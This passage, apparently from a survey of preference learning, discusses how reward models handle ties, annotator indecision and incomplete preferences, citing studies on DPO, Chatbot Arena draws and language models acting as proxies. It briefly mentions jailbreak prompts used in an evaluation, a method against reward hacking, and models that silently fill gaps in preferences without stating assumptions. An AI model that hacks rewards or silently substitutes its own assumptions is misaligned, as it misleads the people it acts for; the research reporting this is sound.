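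Leaving out the incomparable pairs, as in the 2017 experiment, avoids the contradiction. The model then learns that A+ beats A, but not how either compares with B. It will still give B a score, based on what it learned from other comparisons.

### Two formulas with room for a tie

Statisticians worked on ties long before anyone trained a chatbot. C. R. Rao's namesake P. V. Rao and his colleague Lawrence Kupper published one extension of the Bradley-Terry formula in 1967, and Roger Davidson published another in 1970. Both are easiest to write with strengths, which are the exponentials of the scores. If the strengths are a and b, the Rao-Kupper formula is

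P(A wins) = a / (a + θb)

P(tie) = (θ² - 1)ab / ((a + θb)(b + θa))

and Davidson's is

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

B's chance of winning is the same with a and b swapped. The parameters θ and ν control how common ties are, and the formulas reduce to Bradley-Terry when θ is 1 or ν is 0. (Chen and colleagues write 2ν where this version has ν, which halves the parameter.)

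If A has strength 4, B has strength 1, and ν = 1, the denominator in Davidson's formula is 4 + 1 + √(4 × 1) = 7. A wins with probability 4/7, B wins with probability 1/7, and they tie with probability 2/7. The table compares these probabilities with those from the other formulas, using values of θ and ν that each make equally strong responses tie a third of the time.

| Strengths 4 and 1 | A wins | B wins | Tie | A's wins for each of B's |
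|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 80% | 20% | 0% | 4 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 57% | 14% | 29% | 4 |
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 2 | 67% | 11% | 22% | 6 |

The last column differs because the formulas start from different ideas. Rao and Kupper thought that a judge may not be able to detect a small difference, so the judge declares a tie when the difference falls below a threshold. Davidson wanted to keep the psychologist Duncan Luce's principle that the ratio of wins must equal the ratio of strengths. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) points out that Davidson's formula keeps this principle with only one additional parameter.

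Neither formula describes Joel well. In both, ties are most likely when the strengths are equal and become rarer as one option improves. Both also have the limitation that Flanigan and Si found in Bradley-Terry. They depend only on the ratio of the strengths, so two equally excellent responses tie as often as two equally terrible ones.

A threshold helps with the typo, though. Suppose the annotator calls a tie whenever two scores are less than 1 apart. Scores of 0 for A, 0.6 for B and 1.2 for A+ then fit all three labels, because A+ is more than 1 ahead of A while B is within 1 of both.

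The problem returns if the developer also improves the detailed answer. Suppose the annotator prefers the improved version, B+, to B but can't choose between B+ and A. A+ must score at least 1 point more than A, and B+ at least 1 point more than B, so these two gaps add up to at least 2. But A+ must score less than 1 point more than B, and B+ less than 1 point more than A, so these two gaps add up to less than 2. Both sums equal A+ plus B+ minus A minus B, so no set of scores can meet all four conditions. A single score with a threshold, which can represent someone who doesn't notice small differences, therefore can't represent someone who notices both improvements and still can't choose.

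### What training on ties has gained

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) calculates that preferences look weaker than they are when people who would call a tie have to choose. It assumes that people follow the Rao-Kupper formula and split their forced choices evenly. In the example above, half of the 22 percent of ties would then go to each side, so A would win 78 percent of comparisons and B 22 percent. A Bradley-Terry model would estimate that A was 3.5 times as strong as B, although the real figure is 4. With θ at 5, which makes ties much more common, the estimate would be 2.3.

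That result depends on people splitting evenly. When most of them lean the same way, as they did toward the lighter drinker in the kidney study, forced choices can make a weak preference look strong.

Liu and colleagues tested their approach with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A response's score depends on how much more likely the language model has become to write it since training began. They first used a dataset without ties and corrected the loss for the weakening they had calculated. The correction raised a very small model's accuracy on new comparisons from 53 to 60 percent. In a larger model, the corrected version won 54 to 56 percent of comparisons against ordinary DPO, excluding ties, with language models as judges.

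To create data with ties, two language models judged whether pairs of responses in an existing dataset were equally good. Llama 3 found 847 ties among more than 160,000 pairs, and Qwen2 found 3,553. Training that treated these pairs as ties worked better than training on the original labels, which forced a choice between the responses, and the advantage grew with the share of ties in the data. The advantage was smaller with Qwen2's labels, possibly because it labelled too many pairs as ties. The fourfold difference between the two counts is a reason for caution, since at least one of the models must be a poor guide to what people would call a tie.

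Chen and colleagues used automatic scores to choose which pairs counted as ties. They had a model write 32 translations of each sentence and ranked these with a program that measures translation quality. They treated the best and worst translations as a pair with a clear preference, and the two with the closest scores as a tie. They did something similar with summaries of online posts, using the model's own scores to identify ties.

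Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, which has to treat one response as the winner, made the translations and summaries worse. Models trained on the same data with the Rao-Kupper or Davidson formula were about as good as those trained on clear pairs alone, and they changed less from the original model. Developers usually want smaller changes because a model that drifts far from its starting point can lose other abilities.

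The models also became much better at recognising ties. The table gives the results for new translations under the Rao-Kupper formula, with the training setting that worked best.

| Training | Clear pairs recognised | Tied pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87% | 33% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72% | 62% |
| Rao-Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 75% | 72% |

DPO trained only on clear pairs usually gave one of two tied translations a probability of nearly 100 percent. Its training data contained no ties, so nothing in training discouraged a large gap between tied translations. *Reward Lightning* describes the same problem in video models trained with Bradley-Terry, and says that a loss that allows for ties brings the scores of tied videos close together.

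This is good evidence that a model can learn which pairs should be ties, not just how many. But Liu's ties came from language models and Chen's from automatic scores, so neither experiment shows that a model can learn which pairs people hesitate over. Chen's translations were tied because they were almost equally good, so that experiment tested indifference.

*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) also uses ties to mean that two responses are equally good. It takes a preferred response, changes features that shouldn't matter, and labels the old and new versions a tie. This discourages the model from rewarding features such as extra length. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both versions equally, so the method selects the ties that would correct the model most. It doesn't require anyone to be undecided, because the developer knows in advance that the two versions are equally good.

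### Confident scores where annotators split

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have several annotators per comparison, so they can be used to check how a reward model scores pairs that people disagree about. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found such disagreement in 39 percent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs where annotators had only slight preferences. Most of it came from taste or an unclear request. Among the split pairs they examined, differences in length contributed to the disagreement in about four in ten, and outright errors in the responses contributed in 14 percent for MultiPref and 24 percent for HelpSteer2.

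They then trained Bradley-Terry reward models either on the majority's choice for each pair or on every annotator's choice separately. The table shows the average probability that the models gave to the response they favoured in new pairs from MultiPref. The lowest possible value is 0.5.

| Pairs in MultiPref | Trained on majority choices | Trained on all choices |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 |
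| Annotators split | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Most annotators call a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 |

The model trained on majority choices was as confident about split pairs as about agreed ones. Four annotators who disagree can split at most three to one, which would justify a probability of 0.75. The model's 0.798 is therefore too high for any such split.

Training on every choice lowered the figure for split pairs to a believable 0.663. But it lowered the figure for agreed pairs by about the same amount, so the model became less confident in general without learning which pairs divide people. Zhang and colleagues tested this directly by using a small score gap as a sign of disagreement. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, the Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on the two datasets.

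The models did better with pairs that most annotators called a tie, where the gaps were clearly smaller. A margin for ties would therefore identify some of the comparisons that people found equal. It would miss most of the split ones, which is a problem for a developer who wants the assistant to ask users their preference when people's tastes differ. But a split may also mean that annotators disagree firmly and none are undecided.

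### Seven right answers

The best-known test of how reward models handle ties covers another situation, in which a question has many correct answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 such questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should prefer every correct answer to every wrong one, without strongly preferring red to green.

The score combines two requirements. Every correct answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between the worst-scored correct answer and the best-scored wrong one must be larger than the gap between the best- and worst-scored correct answers. Suppose a model gives red 5 points, violet 2 and brown 1, with the other colours between red and violet. The model meets the first requirement because brown, the wrong answer, comes last, but it fails the second because violet is only 1 point ahead of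 brown and 3 behind red.

Leading models did fairly well on these questions. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the best overall result, scored 81.2 out of 100, and the highest score among the top models was 90.6. Training data made a large difference. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4 when trained on one set of comparisons, 56.0 when trained on another and 87.6 when trained on both.

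A reward model can pass and still score red above the other correct answers every time, as long as that gap is small compared with the gap between the correct answers and brown. A language model trained on these scores could then learn to answer "red" more often than it otherwise would. Malik and colleagues accept this because they want the push towards correct answers to be stronger than the push towards less variety.

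The benchmark's questions, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have known right answers and don't leave people torn. It deliberately avoids judging subjective preferences. A high score shows that a reward model can give nearly equal rewards to equally correct answers, but not how it would rate a blunt and a gentle reply to someone whose novel isn't very good.

### What a draw between chatbots means

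Chatbot Arena is a large source of ties reported by people. Its rating systems, like those in chess, usually treat a draw as a sign that the two chatbots are equally strong, and move their ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that this is a mistake. If somebody asks for the capital of France, two chatbots of very different quality will both say Paris, and the draw reflects how easy the question was.

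The researchers used three sets of arena data with about 160,000 comparisons in total, of which 30 to 40 percent were draws. They went through each set in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating them. When they skipped the updates after draws, the predictions became slightly more accurate, typically by 1 to 3 percent of the original accuracy. With the chess rating system Elo, for instance, accuracy on comparisons of search assistants rose from 43.9 to 45.0 percent. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen results didn't help, so the improvement didn't come from using less data.

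GPT-4.1 also rated 3,000 of the questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37 percent more likely on the easiest questions and 35 percent more likely on the most objective ones. Draws were less likely than usual on the most subjective questions, perhaps because people react more strongly to creative writing. They were barely more common between chatbots with similar ratings than between others.

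*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found a clear correlation between closely matched chatbots and frequent ties, which seems to contradict this result. The two findings can both be true if quality has a small, steady effect on ties and the questions have larger ones. The correlation compares pairs of chatbots after averaging hundreds of votes for each pair, which removes most of the chance variation and makes even a modest trend stand out. Tang and colleagues look at single votes, where the question matters a lot. They still found 4 to 11 percent fewer ties between the most unequally rated chatbots. If 35 percent of votes are normally ties, that means 31 to 34 percent for those pairs.

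The argument about easy questions applies to rating chatbots but much less to training reward models. A chatbot's rating is supposed to cover all questions, and a draw on an easy one is little evidence of how the chatbot will do on hard ones. But a reward model scores one response to one question. If two chatbots both correctly answer "Paris", their responses should get nearly equal scores, so a draw is an accurate label.

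### Can developers just drop the ties?

Many developers think ties carry too little information to keep. Davidson's formula offers some support for this view. If A has a strength of 4 and B has a strength of 1, the formula predicts four wins for A for each win for B, whether or not anyone counts the ties. If people behave as the formula predicts, dropping ties wastes data but doesn't distort the scores. If they follow the Rao-Kupper formula instead, dropping ties does distort the scores, because A wins six of the remaining comparisons for each one B wins.

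*RENEW* (2026) also provides experimental support. It trained models to predict what happens in a maze, a sliding puzzle and the puzzle game Sokoban, using comparisons between predictions. Including ties as half-and-half labels sometimes helped and sometimes hurt a little, and most of the differences were small enough to be chance. But a program made these comparisons and called a tie only when two predictions had exactly the same error, so human ties may contain more information or more noise.

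A formula that models ties can fit worse than a simple rule for handling them. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) ranked machine-learning programs by their results on many datasets and found that Davidson's formula fitted clearly worse than dropping the ties, splitting them, or counting each as a win for both sides.

On the other hand, dropping ties makes people look more decisive than they were. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports that counting ties as half-votes shrinks the measured gaps between chatbots, especially the smallest differences, and calls results without ties "best-case" estimates. Training without ties can also make a model overconfident. Chen's translation model trained only on clear pairs made near-certain predictions about pairs that were almost equal.

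Whether to keep ties depends on what the reward model is for. A model meant to recognise when people are undecided needs them, because a dataset of clear choices contains no examples of indecision to learn from. If a developer only wants better translations, dropping ties loses little, and adding them to a loss function that requires a winner may do harm.

Developers who train a reward model without ties can still keep a few hundred tied pairs for testing. If the model scores those pairs as far apart as the pairs people found easy, its confidence on close calls probably has no basis in people's judgments. The test would be more informative if annotators could choose between "equally good" and "can't compare", as they could in 2017, and if researchers kept the "can't compare" answers.

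## Alternatives to a single score: learning from reported indecision

An annotator may be unable to choose between two answers, even after noticing a small improvement to either one. A single score can't represent this indecision. A model of such an annotator has to keep the reasons for each answer separate, and it helps if people can report that they are undecided. Researchers have proposed several such models, but most of the evidence so far comes from simulations or from disagreements between annotators.

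### A thousand strangers or one's mother

Flanigan and Si assume that a person has several priorities, each of which ranks all the possible rules for making a kind of decision. Someone thinking about whom a runaway trolley should spare may want to save as many people as possible and also to save their family. Each ranking is clear on its own, but the two conflict when the choice is between a thousand strangers and the person's mother.

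Each priority has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. They determine the total weight of reasons on each side, a for the first option and b for the second. The person is

indifferent if a + b < t

in conflict if a + b ≥ t and |a - b| < c × (a + b)

where t and c are thresholds. Otherwise, the person prefers the option with the larger total. Suppose Rosa gives numbers a weight of 0.55 and family a weight of 0.45, and both her thresholds are 0.25.

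| What should the trolley spare? | a | b | Sum | Gap | Rosa's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 strangers or her mother | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.10 | Conflict |
| An old sandwich or a plastic bag | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | Indifference |
| 1,000 strangers or one stranger | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Prefers the 1,000 |

Adding one more stranger to the thousand barely changes the totals, so Rosa stays torn, just as Joel did after the whipped cream.

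Bradley-Terry, which uses only the gap, predicts that Rosa will save the strangers rather than her mother 73 percent of the time, given the amount of randomness Flanigan and Si chose for their simulations. With the same randomness, their own model predicts that she will report conflict 79 percent of the time, choose the strangers 18 percent and choose her mother 3 percent.

Setting both thresholds to zero turns this model into Bradley-Terry, provided that every priority can be applied to one decision at a time, but some priorities apply only to several decisions together. Suppose someone has to give each of two identical gifts to either their brother or a stranger, and puts 90 percent of the weight on equal shares and 10 percent on family. Equality doesn't settle who should get the first gift, because that depends on who gets the second. When the person is asked about each gift separately,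 the arguments from equality cancel out, and the person chooses the brother both times because he is family. A model fitted to those answers gives the brother both gifts, which is nearly the worst result by the person's own standards. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of forced choices about single gifts can reveal how much this person cares about equality. The questions would have to cover both gifts together.

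### How forced answers distort the estimates

Flanigan and Si's results on learning all come from 40 simulated people, each with a different set of weights for five features. A program estimated these weights from choices between two candidates, on the assumption that everyone answers as Bradley-Terry predicts. The simulated people did so when they had a preference, but when they were undecided, they chose by chance, habit or bias.

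The estimated weights were then off by 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error. When undecided people answered as Bradley-Terry assumes, the error was negligible. Flanigan and Si also used the estimated weights to pick the best of five candidates. The table shows how much value these picks lost, as a share of the difference between the best and worst candidates.

| What undecided people did | Loss on average | Loss in the worst case |
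|---|---|---|
| Flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important priority that favoured either side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

In 38 of 40 simulations, people who followed their most important priority made it look even more important than it was. In 35 of 40, those who chose candidates like themselves seemed to value the features they happened to have. Coin flips added errors without shifting the weights in either of these directions.

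The small average losses make sense because many random sets of five candidates have a clear winner, which would still rank first under slightly wrong weights. That may be good enough for recommending films, but a loss of 39 percent on one pair of patients is much harder to accept when allocating kidneys.

The simulated people may rarely have been torn, because Flanigan and Si drew the weights so that one feature usually dominates, and someone who cares about only one feature is never in conflict. With thresholds of 0.25, that person would be indifferent between the two options in about 44 percent of randomly chosen pairs. The distortions may therefore have come mostly from indifference, and people with strong opposing reasons might behave differently.

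### Fewer questions when people can say "undecided"

Flanigan and Si next let the simulated people report indecision and gave the program a formula for learning from those reports. They compared this with forced choices and with the common practice of discarding undecided answers. The table gives the results with both thresholds at 0.4. The error is summed over all five weights and can be at most 2.

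| Method | Error after 100 questions | Average loss after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Learn from undecided answers | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Forced choices | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Discard undecided answers | 0.34 | 1.8% |

When undecided answers were allowed, the error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, whereas with forced choices it was still three times that after 100. The difference matters because most people will answer a few dozen comparisons but not hundreds.

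A simpler case shows why an undecided answer can be informative. Suppose a person cares about two features, with weights w and 1 - w, and a question sets one against the other. If the answers involve no randomness, a forced choice shows only whether w is above or below 0.5. If c is 0.25, "undecided" shows that w is between 0.375 and 0.625, a quarter of the possible range. Definite answers also become more informative, because they show that w is outside that band.

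The program learned almost as quickly when it had to estimate the thresholds along with the weights. It also did almost as well when the simulated people could report only "undecided", without distinguishing indifference from conflict. So there is little reason to ask which they mean just to speed up learning, but it may be worth asking when deciding what to do next, because someone who is indifferent will accept either option, while someone in conflict may want a say in the choice.

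Reporting indecision would probably save fewer questions with real people than it did in the simulation. The simulated people reported indifference without error, while their definite choices included random errors, so the program received some perfectly reliable answers that no survey could provide. The program also chose each question to be as informative as possible, which Flanigan and Si say may have increased the benefit. They add that real people might overuse "undecided" to save effort, the same worry that leads pollsters to leave out "don't know". On the other hand, the comparison favored forced choice by having the simulated people resolve every hesitation exactly as Bradley-Terry assumes. Forced choice did better at the highest thresholds, where people were undecided about so much that their reports carried little information.

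To show that people could give such reports, Flanigan and Si reanalysed the 20 kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues, each of which covered three choices. They looked for five signs of indecision: saying the choice was hard, changing one's mind mid-sentence, going back and forth, hedging, and discomfort with having to choose. Eighteen people showed at least one sign, and eight did so on at least two of their three choices. Keswani and colleagues had counted only six people who expressed uncertainty about their judgments. The difference may be due to Flanigan and Si's looser criteria, which counted phrases such as "I guess". The interviews show that people express hesitation when they think aloud, but nobody was offered an "undecided" button. The coin flips in McElfresh's surveys are better evidence that people will use one.

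### Utility functions that must all agree

Economists have an older way of describing people who can't rank everything. Robert Aumann argued in 1962 that completeness, the assumption that people can rank any two options, is too strong for describing economic behaviour, as *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) recounts. Truman Bewley applied a unanimity rule to people who are unsure of the probabilities, under which they prefer one option to another only if it is better under every set of probabilities they take seriously.

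Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004) worked out when a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences over gambles. Each function scores how much a person values each option. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) builds on their result and interprets such preferences as unanimity among several complete rankings. Option A is at least as good as option B only if every function scores A at least as high.

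Two functions are enough to represent the annotator whose preferences a single score could not. The first below rewards brevity and the second rewards detail. Correcting a typo slightly raises an answer's value on both.

| Answer | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer, A | 8 | 3 |
| Short answer, corrected, A+ | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Detailed answer, B | 3 | 8 |
| Detailed answer, corrected, B+ | 3.5 | 8.5 |

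Both functions rank A+ above A and B+ above B. They differ on every comparison between a short answer and a detailed one, so the annotator remains undecided about those comparisons, whether or not either answer has been corrected.

Requiring unanimity can be too strict. If the short answer scored 8 for brevity and 7.9 for detail, nearly matching B's detail, the annotator would still count as undecided, although most people would probably pick the short answer. McElfresh's formula for conflict had a similar weakness. A less strict version lets each function mix both qualities. If one function gives brevity 70 percent of the weight and the other gives it 30 percent, A and B are still incomparable, but a short answer that scores 8 for brevity and 7 for detail now beats B on both functions.

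The set also doesn't capture how much a choice matters. If two functions disagree very slightly about the sandwich and the plastic bag, the pair counts as incomparable, just like the thousand strangers and Rosa's mother. Flanigan and Si's first threshold is meant to separate these cases.

To learn more than one function, a program needs choices in which people can keep both options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* demonstrates this with a simulated person whose options are numbers. When offered 2.8 and 6.8, the person keeps only 6.8, which scores higher on both hidden functions (9.47 against 7.25, and 3.05 against 1.79). When offered 5.2 and 6.8, the person keeps both, because 5.2 scores slightly lower on the first function (9.1) but much higher on the second (8.88). The program sees only which options the person keeps, and from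 that it estimates both functions and how uncertain each estimate is. The researchers told it in advance that there were two functions, which nobody would know about a real person.

Drago and colleagues bring a related idea closer to ordinary reward modelling, with a formula that infers several scores for each outcome from people's comparisons. The formula is meant to help train programs that pursue several goals at once.

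### A spread of scores

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, take a different approach and give each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the model outputs an average, m, and a standard deviation, s, which measures how widely the scores spread. In another, it outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. The first version predicts choices with

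P(A over B) = Φ((m_A - m_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal distribution. This is the chance that a random score for A is higher than a random score for B.

The spread is supposed to capture "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the model's input. To measure how much of it a dataset contains, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

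r² = variance of the averages / (variance of the averages + average of s²)

If r² is 1, the responses themselves explain all the variation in scores. If it is 0.5, hidden context accounts for half.

They tested this on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators had judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. r² was 0.89 when they trained the model only on helpfulness judgments and 0.77 when they trained it only on harmlessness judgments. When they combined the two without labeling which standard each judgment used, r² fell to 0.53. The diagnostic had therefore detected the conflict between the two standards without those labels.

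But Siththaranjan and colleagues define hidden context broadly enough to include differences between annotators, the day of the week and random errors in one person's judgment. If each person judges a blunt review of someone's novel once, the model will learn the same spread whether the annotators form two fixed camps or all waver. A low r² is a good reason to look more closely at a dataset, but it doesn't show that anyone was undecided.

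The model also can't represent the annotator with the short and detailed answers, because it draws each score independently. Suppose it predicts that the annotator will choose each corrected answer over its original nine times in ten. It must then predict that at least one corrected answer will beat the original version of the other answer about 82 percent of the time or more, however wide the spreads are. The set of utility functions avoids this because each function scores all four answers, so one that gives more weight to brevity raises the scores of A and A+ together.

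A normal distribution has only one peak, so it shows two opposed camps as a broad hump in the middle. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model whose distributions can have several peaks. Several peaks appeared more often on examples where annotators disagreed more. They are better evidence of polarisation than a wide hump, although one ambivalent person could also produce two peaks.

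Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that comparisons alone can't fix the size of the spread. If every average and every spread doubles, all the predicted choices stay the same. (So does r², which is a ratio.) Their remedy is to ask two further questions about each response: whether it is above a low quality threshold, and whether it is above a high one. If z₁ and z₂ are the normal-distribution values for the shares of "yes" answers, then

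s = (high threshold - low threshold)/(z₁ - z₂)

With thresholds at 0 and 2, a response rated above the low threshold in 84 percent of judgments and above the high one in 16 percent has an average of 1 and a spread of about 1. If those figures are 60 and 40 percent, the average is still 1 but the spread is about 4. A simple comparison between these two responses would come out even, so it would not show the difference in spread.

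Existing datasets rarely contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them with other reward models and AI judges. They report better reward models on four datasets with split votes, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. But a model can't learn from these labels whether any person hesitated. A developer would have to ask the same people the two questions more than once to find that out.

### Getting a training signal back

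Developers usually train a language model to maximise one number, so each of these richer models has to produce one in the end.

| Model | What it can express | Data it needs | What training can maximise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score with a margin for ties | Options that are nearly equal | Choices and ties | The score |
| Spread of scores | How much judgments of a response vary | Choices, plus quality labels to fix the scale | The average or a low percentile |
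| Set of utility functions | Incomparability that survives small improvements | Choices in which people can keep both options | An average of the functions |
| Weighted priorities | Conflict and indifference as separate states | Choices, "undecided" answers and a list of priorities | The weighted sum |

Aumann showed that, for the kind of incomplete preferences he studied, there is a single utility function that never contradicts the preferences a person does have. The average of the two functions for the short and detailed answers is one example. It gives A and B 5.5 each, and A+ and B+ 6 each, so it ranks each corrected answer above its original. But it also ranks A+ above B, which the annotator never did. The same happens with Rosa, whose weighted sum favours the thousand strangers by 0.10. Flanigan and Si use this sum to measure losses, but they don't claim that the person most prefers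 the option with the highest sum.

A developer can therefore train on the single number and keep the richer model alongside it. When the two utility functions rank the options differently, or Rosa's totals fall in the range for conflict, the number does not justify acting without asking.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the spread in the score itself, ranking responses by a very low percentile so that a response ranks high only if nearly all of its possible scores are good. They tried this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot, such as a request for an encyclopedia article on tools for cutting down a stop sign. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25.1 percent of cases. Ranking by the low percentile reduced this to 20.3 percent with the normal distribution and 13.4 percent with the other version.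 Accuracy at recognising the more helpful of two ordinary answers fell from 68.2 to about 66 percent. The researchers only ranked existing answers and didn't train a chatbot on the new scores.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) does something similar during training by reducing the reward wherever human annotations vary a lot. This makes sense when variation is a sign of danger, but it would also reduce the reward for a blunt review of a novel, because people are divided or torn about bluntness. A chatbot trained this way would learn to avoid whatever makes people hesitate and might never identify which users wanted the blunt review.

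### Passing hesitation or lasting values?

People sometimes hesitate because they are tired, or because a sad detail has just caught their attention. A model that learns from every hesitation could wrongly treat these moments as a lasting conflict of values. Flanigan and Si partly allow for this by modelling a person's priorities separately from how they answer questions. They acknowledge that the way a question is asked can change how people weigh their reasons, and that it can be hard to tell whether people's values have changed or only their answers.

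How much harm this does depends on what the program assumes. Suppose Rosa's weights were 0.7 for numbers and 0.3 for family. The gap between the strangers and her mother would be 0.4, so with her threshold c at 0.25 she would choose the strangers. One evening she is tired, her threshold rises to 0.5, and she answers "undecided". A program that still assumes 0.25 will wrongly infer that her weight for numbers is below 0.625. If it estimated a new threshold for each session, it could attribute her answer to a higher threshold that evening. Flanigan and Si's program can estimate thresholds, but only one pair for all of a person's answers. Their simulated people have fixed priorities and never get tired, so the simulations can't show how serious the problem is.

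Forced choices can also be unstable. People in the repeated kidney studies often changed their answers even without an option to be undecided, and a choice made on a bad evening is recorded like any other preference. Still, instability is an especially strong objection to models that rely on reported indecision. If "undecided" is as unstable in moral choices as "don't know" is in surveys, these richer models get their advantage from some of the least repeatable answers people give.

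Researchers could test this by having people choose between kidney patients in several sessions, with "undecided" as an option. They would fit a model to the early sessions and check whether it predicted which new pairs left each person undecided a few weeks later. The model would have to beat a simple rule based on how often that person is undecided and how similar the patients are. If it couldn't, it would be better to use the extra questions to ask the person again than to fit a more complicated model.

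## Acting for someone who has not decided

A reward model can simply record that a person is undecided, but a proxy acting for that person has to deal with the indecision before the polls close or the tickets sell out. Since the indecision doesn't always matter, the proxy should first work out whether resolving it could change the right action.

### When a gap makes no difference

Five neighbours vote on what to build on an empty lot. A first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Two of the neighbours have handed in incomplete ballots.

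| Voter | Ballot |
|---|---|
| Ada | Park, library, pool |
| Ben | Park, pool, library |
| Cem | Library, park, pool |
| Dina | Park above pool, library not placed |
| Eli | Library above pool, park not placed |

The three complete ballots give the park 5 points, the library 3 and the pool 1. Dina's and Eli's ballots can each end up in three ways, which makes nine possible elections. The table shows the park's points, then the library's.

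| | Eli puts the park first | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina puts the library first | 8-6 | 7-7 | 6-7 |
| Second | 9-5 | 8-6 | 7-6 |
| Last | 9-4 | 8-5 | 7-5 |

The park and the library are possible winners, meaning that each wins under at least one way of filling the gaps. The pool can't win because it never gets more than 3 points. A necessary winner would win in all nine cases, and no option does. *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners Given Partial Orders* (2014) credits both terms to Konczak and Lang (2005), and *Spatial Voting with Incomplete Voter Information* (2023) notes that a necessary winner may not exist.

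A single answer can settle which option wins, though. If Dina puts the park above the library, or Eli puts the park first, the park wins whatever the other person thinks, so nobody needs to ask them.

Checking for a necessary winner is quick under scoring rules like this one. To test the park, a program takes one rival at a time and completes each ballot in the way that hurts the park most against that rival. Finding possible winners is harder, because a single set of completed ballots has to put the candidate ahead of all its rivals at once. *Algorithmic Techniques for Necessary and Possible Winners* (2020) reports that this problem is NP-complete for nearly all such rules, so no known method is fast for every large election. The exceptions are rules that count only first places or only last places.

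These definitions treat a gap in a ballot as a preference that exists but hasn't been recorded. If Dina really can't rank the library, there is no complete ballot to discover. A necessary winner is still a safe choice for her because it would win however she eventually ranked the library, much like an option that is best under every utility function in a set.

### Filling the gap silently

A proxy can do this check only if it detects the gap. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* also put simpler questions to the four models that ranked bundles of gifts by their best item: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Each model got ranked lists of 50 to 200 items, with questions such as where an item stood or how the person would rank four of them. When a complete list of up to 100 items settled the answer, all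 four models were right at least 96 percent of the time.

The researchers then cut off the ends of the lists. When two of the four items to be ranked were missing, the right response was to rank only the other two, and the prompt asked for "only ranked" items. GPT-5.2, Claude and gpt-oss never ranked only those two, and Gemini did so in at most 20 percent of cases. Some responses added the missing items in alphabetical order, and others assumed the question contained a typo.

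In another task, the models saw many people's rankings and had to count how many preferred one item to another. With complete rankings of 50 items, GPT-5.2 was always right and Gemini was right 90 percent of the time. With incomplete rankings, accuracy fell to 40 and 10 percent respectively. Most of the wrong totals were what the models would get by assuming that anyone who listed only the first item preferred it to the second. That assumption is defensible, and the benchmark's own matching tasks treat an item missing from a list as unacceptable. But a proxy that relies on an assumption should state it. On the bundle questions, no model stated its rule as an assumption in more than 17 percent of responses.

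Offering "not enough information" as an answer improved accuracy on some questions and reduced it on others. In one task, the model saw separate comparisons, such as A over B and B over C, and had to work out whether a chain of them connected two items. Without this option, Claude recognised none of the unconnected pairs in the largest set of comparisons. With it, Claude recognised all of them, but its accuracy on connected pairs fell from 100 to 33 percent.

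The researchers also tried several prompts on the bundle questions. The table shows the percentage of correct responses separately for the 30 questions where the preferences settled the comparison and the 30 where they left it open.

| Prompt | GPT-5.2, settled | GPT-5.2, open | gpt-oss, settled | gpt-oss, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| "Not enough information" option | 97 | 0 | 83 | 37 |
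| General warning not to assume an answer | 43 | 80 | 73 | 63 |
| Worked examples | 93 | 10 | 97 | 83 |

The warning mostly replaced one kind of error with another. gpt-oss did well with worked examples, but what models learned from them didn't carry over to other kinds of gap. Claude's rate of recognizing items missing from a list rose from 0 to 97 percent after examples about missing items, but stayed at 0 after examples about bundles.

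Some requests have no solution even when everyone's preferences are complete. The researchers included house exchanges and pairings between two groups in which every arrangement would give some people a reason to break it up. GPT-5.2 reported that there was no solution in 109 of 180 such cases when the prompt allowed an empty answer, and in none when it didn't.

### Asking too much

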